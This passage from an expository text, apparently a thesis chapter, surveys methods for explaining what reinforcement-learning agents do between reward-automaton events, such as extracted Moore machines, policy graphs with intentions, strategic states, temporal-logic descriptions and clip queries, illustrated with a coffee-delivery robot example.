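A display that uses only the reward automaton shows the same sentence for an agent that walks straight to the office and for one that leaves tracks across a wet floor. To tell these agents apart, an observer needs information from the trained agent itself, either from inside its network or from recordings of its behavior. Several methods turn this information into explanations, and most of them cover the intervals between events, in forms ranging from a table of moves to a video.

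### Extracting a machine from the network

Some policies have a memory. A recurrent neural network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every step and uses to choose the next action. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted such networks into Moore machines, which output an action in each state. A probe can only look for the state of an automaton that somebody already has, whereas this method needs no automaton to begin with. It has five steps:

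1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states, along with the features it extracts from each image.
2. Train two small networks to compress and reconstruct these recordings, one for the hidden states and one for the features. The units in the middle of each network can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so every recording turns into one of a finite number of codes.
3. Insert both networks into the policy, so that its memory and its view of the image pass through the codes. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original policy's action probabilities.
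4. Run the modified policy and list the codes that occur. Each memory code becomes a state of the machine and each image code becomes an input symbol. A table records which state follows which.
5. Merge states and symbols with a standard minimization algorithm, which leaves the machine's actions unchanged.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on three small problems for which they knew the correct machine. Using four code sizes for each problem, they recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table shows one of the highest-scoring machines for each game.

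| Game | Score of the original policy | Score of the machine | States before merging | States after merging | Input symbols after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 | 27 |

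A machine with a single input symbol cannot react to the image. In Freeway, the policy moves up at every step. In Bowling, it plays a fixed series of actions and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching the game. A viewer would probably think the policy was aiming at the pins.

The machine for Breakout scored much lower than the original agent because it never presses the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. The compression networks had reconstructed such rare moments poorly. An explanation from this machine would therefore be wrong about the agent's behavior in an unusual situation, when an observer is most likely to want an explanation.

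A Moore machine has an action for every step, so it completely covers the intervals between events. But its states are unnamed codes, and Koul and colleagues left interpreting them for future work.

### Why the smallest machine is hard to read

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging made the minimized machines very difficult to interpret. In Pong, for example, frames that a person would consider unrelated all led to the same state. The algorithm merges whatever situations it can without changing the policy's actions, even if they have nothing else in common.

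The algorithm can also merge states in many ways, because most combinations of state and input symbol never occur in play. Before merging, the Pong machine in the table had 373 states and 372 input symbols, which makes 138,756 combinations. Only a few of them ever occur, and the algorithm can fill in the rest in any way.

The same thing could happen with an agent that always starts on (3, 7) in the office grid and moves down, right, down and down. If each cell has its own input symbol, two states are enough, one for "down" and one for "right". The "down" state then includes both the step that picks up the coffee and the step that delivers it. The reward automaton at least distinguishes these two steps.

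Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the large machine and simplified only the drawing. They replaced each run of states without a branch by a single arrow, unrolled loops that the agent passes through only once, and drew parallel arrows as one. The remaining states are the *decision points*, where the next step depends on what the agent observes. This reduced a Pong machine with several hundred states to one decision point, where the agent chose among three loops at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

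Researchers tested whether an agent's choices at decision points matter by removing one branch at a time, sending the agent down the most common branch instead, and measuring the score again. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point this way without lowering the score, so the policies could have played each game from a fixed list of actions.

This test shows whether a choice affects the score, but an agent can make real choices that do not affect it. The Pong agent, for example, responded to the ball's starting position. "It chose this loop because the ball started slightly higher" could be a faithful explanation, though of little use.

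For Pong, Koul and colleagues found a machine in which the current image determines the action and memory is unnecessary, while Danesh and colleagues found one in which the agent can follow a fixed sequence and the image is unnecessary. Both descriptions can fit the same play, because the games had no randomness and almost every image occurred at only one point in the sequence. To learn which one the network relies on, researchers would have to change the image while keeping the memory fixed, or the reverse, as in the swap test for the automaton state.

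Outside Atari, the method gave readable results on simple control tasks. For an agent that balances a pole on a cart, only two decision points remained after pruning, and the agent switched from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. But the state machine for an agent that lands a spacecraft still had 184 of its 195 decision points. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, episodes had few states in common and the machines were no longer easy to analyze. The same problem would probably arise with a robot in a real office.

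### Giving an intention a probability

Other methods use only recordings of the agent's behavior, without inspecting its network. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of predicates, such as "the agent is holding soup" or "the pot is empty". Each combination of true and false predicates that occurs in the recordings becomes a node in a *policy graph*. The method estimates P(s′, a | s) by counting how often the agent took action a in node s and reached node s′ next.

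The user then proposes some desires that the agent might have. A desire d consists of a set of nodes and an action that would fulfill it there, for example "interact" when the agent is holding soup and facing the serving counter. The agent's intention I(s) is the probability that it will fulfill the desire at some point after reaching node s. It satisfies

I(s) = P(the agent fulfills d on its next action | s) + Σ P(s′, a | s) · I(s′),

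where the sum covers the transitions that do not fulfill d. The software starts from the nodes where the agent can fulfill the desire and works backward.

In the task with coffee and mail, the automaton's start state does not show which item the agent will fetch first. The agent's intentions can show this, but the user has to word the desire carefully. A good agent always fetches both items eventually, so its intention to pick up either one is close to 1 everywhere at the start. The desire should instead be "pick up the mail while carrying nothing".

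Suppose the recordings show that an agent carrying nothing turns toward the mail room at a junction 80% of the time, and otherwise goes and gets coffee. In the mail corridor it picks up the mail 95% of the time and returns to the junction 5% of the time. Then

I(junction) = 0.8 × I(corridor) and I(corridor) = 0.95 + 0.05 × I(junction),

which gives about 0.79 at the junction and 0.99 in the corridor.

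The method ignores intentions whose probability is below a *commitment threshold*, because a display should not mention every unlikely one. With a threshold of 0.5, the display would read "It is going for the mail" as soon as the agent reached the junction, while with 0.9 the message would appear only once the agent had entered the corridor. With a lower threshold, the display offers an explanation more of the time but is wrong more often.

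The graph can also be used to explain a single move. Turning into the corridor raises the probability of getting the mail first from 79% to 99%, so the software would list getting the mail as the purpose of the turn. This explanation is based on where such turns usually lead, and the network may have made the turn for some other reason.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. They built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps and proposed three desires: to deliver soup, to start cooking in an empty pot, and to add an onion to a pot that already had one. With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it in 91% of cases. In another kitchen, agents that specialized in delivery had an intention only 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game.

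The gaps were informative too. In one kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player was never in a position to fulfill any of the desires. The pair earned points only because its partner did all the work. In another episode, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps while both pots were full of soup and it waited for a plate that its partner did not pass over. Later it stood near the serving counter holding soup and kept turning toward an onion on the counter, a situation that had not occurred in the recordings.

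No people took part in these tests. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define interpretability as the share of time in which the agent has an intention above the threshold, so 77% does not mean that a reader would understand 77% of the agent's behavior.

The level of detail in a policy graph between events depends on its predicates. If no predicate records whether the floor is wet, the graph doesn't distinguish a wet corridor from a dry one. The user can add that predicate after training and rebuild the graph from the same recordings, but only if the recordings include the state of the floor. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend keeping the full recordings for this reason.

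### Finding intermediate goals

People often explain a long walk by the places along the way, such as "It is heading for the east door." *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) presents a method that looks for such places automatically. The method requires the probability p that the agent, following its policy, will move from each state to each other state, and it gives each move a length of −log p. Adding these lengths corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the shortest path between two states is the one the agent is most likely to take.

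The method then groups states connected by likely paths into clusters. For each state in a cluster, it counts how many of the most likely paths out of the cluster pass through that state. It selects the states with the highest counts as *strategic states*, with a penalty for choosing several that are close together.

Luss and colleagues tried this on a grid of four rooms with a goal in one corner. The software had no map of the walls, but its clusters matched the rooms almost exactly, and its strategic states were the doorways. In the two rooms next to the goal room, it ranked the doorway to that room first. A reward automaton with "goal" as its only proposition would stay in one state for the whole trip, while strategic states divide it into stages. They would also help in the example of the two coffee machines. A junction on the way to the far machine could be a strategic state, but the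 near machine would not be one, because it stands at a dead end that the optimal robot never enters.

In larger environments, the method considers only states within a few steps of the current one. In a task with a locked door, it identified facing the key and then holding it as intermediate goals. A hand-written reward automaton would probably have an event for holding the key, but facing the key happens between events.

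Luss and colleagues also ran a user study with a small version of Pac-Man. They trained one policy to eat all the food and another to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations of these policies and said which policy each one described, or answered "Unclear". Half of the 20 explanations used strategic states. The other half used pictures of rules from VIPER, a method that approximates a policy with a decision tree. After the researchers removed five apparent duplicates, 32 responses remained, from people with technical backgrounds. Participants identified the policy significantly more often with strategic states (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" for fewer than 5% of those explanations and for more than 25% of the VIPER explanations.

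Participants in this study had to identify what the agent had learned to pursue. A reward automaton would show this goal directly, because an agent rewarded for eating food would have a different automaton from one rewarded for hunting ghosts. Participants did not predict the agent's route or next move. The study therefore supports strategic states over decision trees for showing an agent's goal, but we don't know how well strategic states help people predict what the agent will do to reach it.

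### Describing strategies in temporal logic

Temporal logic can describe what an agent does as well as what it should do. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, used it for battles in the video game StarCraft II, in which the agent has to destroy an enemy command center. They recorded 1,000 battles for each agent and described every step with 51 features, such as whether the enemy had defenders or which target the agent was attacking. Software sorted the battles into clusters of similar behavior. It then searched each cluster for formulas of two kinds:

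- when a condition holds, the agent takes a certain action for some time;
- the agent keeps taking a certain action until it reaches a goal.

A formula scores well if the agent satisfies it much more often than a randomly moving agent does. This filters out formulas that are true of almost any behavior. The formulas also allow exceptions, because a strict "always" would be false for an agent that does something 95% of the time.

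One of the agents followed rules that the researchers had written, so they could compare the formulas with those rules, and the two matched well. For battles with a clear path to the command center, the software found that the agent attacks the center until it is destroyed, and that it does so when there are no defenders. This is an unusually direct check of faithfulness, but it is easier than it looks. The researchers chose the features partly with the hand-written rules in mind, so the software already had the terms needed to describe those rules.

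Sequeira and colleagues also studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which destroyed the command center in 13% of battles, compared with 52% for the rule-based agent. Its battles formed clusters that were less distinct, one of which contained only two battles. In another, the agent captured a building that supplied aircraft, attacked the command center with them, and often moved its ground troops away from the enemy. A reward automaton could record the capture of the building, but the ground troops' retreat took place between the events that such an automaton records.

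*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) looks for formulas that separate good policies from bad ones. The tool tries formulas in order of size and calculates the exact probability that each policy satisfies them, which requires a complete model of the environment. It accepts a formula if every good policy is clearly more likely to satisfy it than any bad policy. If no single formula works, it tries combinations.

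Their introductory example is the coffee task with a slippery floor. A possible result is that, with at least 90% probability, the agent gets coffee and then reaches the office, and that, also with at least 90% probability, it never steps on a decoration. This formula has almost the same content as the coffee task's reward machine, but it describes what the good agents actually achieve rather than what earns the reward.

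Tests on a frozen lake with holes compared ten policies trained to reach a campsite and avoid the holes with ten trained only to reach the campsite. The tool took under two seconds to find that the first group stayed out of the holes with a probability above 76%. The hardest of the five comparisons took 24 seconds.

If developers gave this tool one group of coffee robots that cross the wet floor and another that go around it, the tool could quickly find "never steps on a wet floor", provided "wet" was among the propositions. With only "coffee", "office" and "decoration", it would find no difference, because the groups would then differ only in arriving one step earlier or later, and the short formulas it searches cannot express a count that high. A formula taken from behavior thus omits the same information as the reward automaton if both use the same propositions. Readers of the formula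 may also struggle with temporal logic, as participants did in the studies of formal specifications.

### Letting users ask for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) shows users video clips of the agent and leaves them to describe its behavior themselves. The user fills in a short form with conditions for the start of a clip, its end and what happens in between. The system translates the request into a temporal-logic formula, uses an automaton to search a library of clips, and plays the matches. The automaton reads events in much the same way as a reward automaton, but it selects recordings instead of issuing rewards.

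In one example, the agent drives on a highway with several lanes. A user asks for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4, watches how the car changes lanes, and then asks for clips in which it also stays behind another car the whole time. The form for requesting highway clips allows 30,000 different requests. In a second example, the agent guides a frog across a road, and the frog sometimes hops backward for no apparent reason. A user can ask for clips in which the frog hops backward even though the road ahead is clear.

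Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, people without expert knowledge could understand and write requests. In the second, participants with some knowledge of AI had to find faults in agents, and they did better with the system than with a fixed selection of clips. Amitai and colleagues observed these participants forming, testing and sometimes rejecting guesses about the agent. Of the methods in this section, this one has the most relevant evidence from people, because finding faulty behavior is close to what an observer of the coffee robot would want to do.

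A video also shows behavior that nobody thought to name. A user could ask for clips that start when the robot picks up the coffee and end at the office, and would see it walk through the water even if the form had no entry for wet floors. But a clip doesn't show why the robot acts as it does, and viewers may invent a reason. They may also watch three clean deliveries and conclude that every delivery is clean, much as participants in the temporal-logic studies accepted a rule after finding a few winning routes.

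### Working back to a reward automaton

The method of Shehab and colleagues also starts from the policy, but it infers a reward machine from differences in how the agent acts on the same cell after different histories. A good coffee agent's move from (4, 6) depends on whether it has the coffee, so the inferred machine needs at least two states. One state is enough for an agent that follows a fixed route with or without coffee.

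Several machines can fit the same behavior. Their states may be numbered differently. One machine may also merge states that another keeps separate, if the agent should act the same way in each, as with success and failure in the block-stacking example. Different rewards can also make the same policy optimal, as when a designer adds shaping rewards to a machine.

The method also assumes that the agent is optimal for some machine, but real agents have habits that serve no purpose. For example, an agent might take the left corridor after using one coffee cell and the right corridor after using the other, even though both routes are equally good. An inferred machine might then need an extra state to account for a difference that has nothing to do with the reward.

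Comparing an inferred machine with the designer's machine is still useful. If the designer's machine has two states but the agent's behavior requires only one, the agent may be ignoring the coffee. However, the inferred machine does not help explain behavior between events, because it also changes state only when the labels change.

### The methods compared

| Method | Source | Vocabulary | Check of faithfulness | Coverage between events | Main cost |
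|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward automaton | the reward | the designer's propositions | swap the state and compare moves | the current stage only | very low while the agent runs |
| Extracted Moore machine | the network's memory and inputs | codes without names | let the machine play and compare scores; remove branches | an action at every step | access to the network; work to interpret states |
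| Policy graph with intentions | recorded behavior | the user's predicates | count how often intentions come true | every step, as finely as the predicates allow | many recordings; good predicates |
| Strategic states | the policy's transition probabilities | example situations | test whether results stay stable | intermediate goals | a simulator; long calculations |
| Temporal-logic descriptions | recordings, or a model of the environment and policy | chosen features or propositions | compare with known rules; calculate probabilities | whatever the features describe | good features; a search through formulas |
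| Clips on request | recorded behavior | predicates for the request, video for the answer | compare clips with new episodes | everything visible | a clip library; the viewer's time |
| Inferred reward automaton | a near-optimal policy | given propositions | compare with the policy's moves after different histories | the current stage only | enough data on every relevant history |

Most of these checks test whether an explanation agrees with the agent's behavior. Only swapping the automaton state and removing branches can support a claim about causes, because they intervene and measure the effect. An explanation based on recordings of the agent may therefore still be unfaithful.

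### Stage and conduct in the coffee task

The reward automaton and policy-based methods complement each other because the automaton identifies the stage of the task in familiar words and with little computation, and a policy-based method can describe how this particular agent behaves within that stage.

The automaton state also improves the policy-based description. In the short office-grid episode, a policy graph whose nodes contain only the position would show a 50% chance of moving left from (4, 6) and a 50% chance of moving down, which is wrong on both visits. Adding the automaton state to each node corrects this.

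Developers could record many trips by the trained robot in the building with the wet floor, storing the automaton state with every step. They would add predicates for things an observer might care about, such as wet floors, the mail room and the two corridors. They would then count what the robot does between picking up the coffee and reaching the office. If it crosses the wet floor on 188 of 200 trips, the estimated probability of crossing is 94%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The display could then read "It has the coffee. It will probably cross the wet floor on its way to the office."

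With this addition, the display would no longer show the same text for the four agents in the proposed experiment on people:

| Agent | From the reward automaton | From the policy |
|---|---|---|
| takes the shortest route | "It has the coffee." | "It will go straight to the office." |
| makes a detour | "It has the coffee." | "It will pass the mail room on its way to the office." |
| crosses the wet floor | "It has the coffee." | "It will cross the wet floor on its way to the office." |
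| ignores the automaton state | "It has the coffee." | "It is going to the office, and would do so without coffee too." |

Recordings are enough for the first three agents. The fourth never arrives without coffee in ordinary episodes, so developers have to take the coffee away in a simulator and see where the agent goes.

The sentences about the wet floor are predictions. To display a reason, such as "It is crossing the wet floor because that way is shorter", developers need another test. They could lengthen the wet route by two steps in the simulator so that the dry route is shorter. If the robot switches to the dry route, the reason has some support. If it still crosses the water, distance was probably not the reason, and the robot may have learned to use that corridor.

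After developers retrain the robot, the display's sentence about the wet floor still describes the old policy, so they have to record new trips before showing it again. The sentence about the coffee stays correct as long as the labels and the reward machine are still correct.
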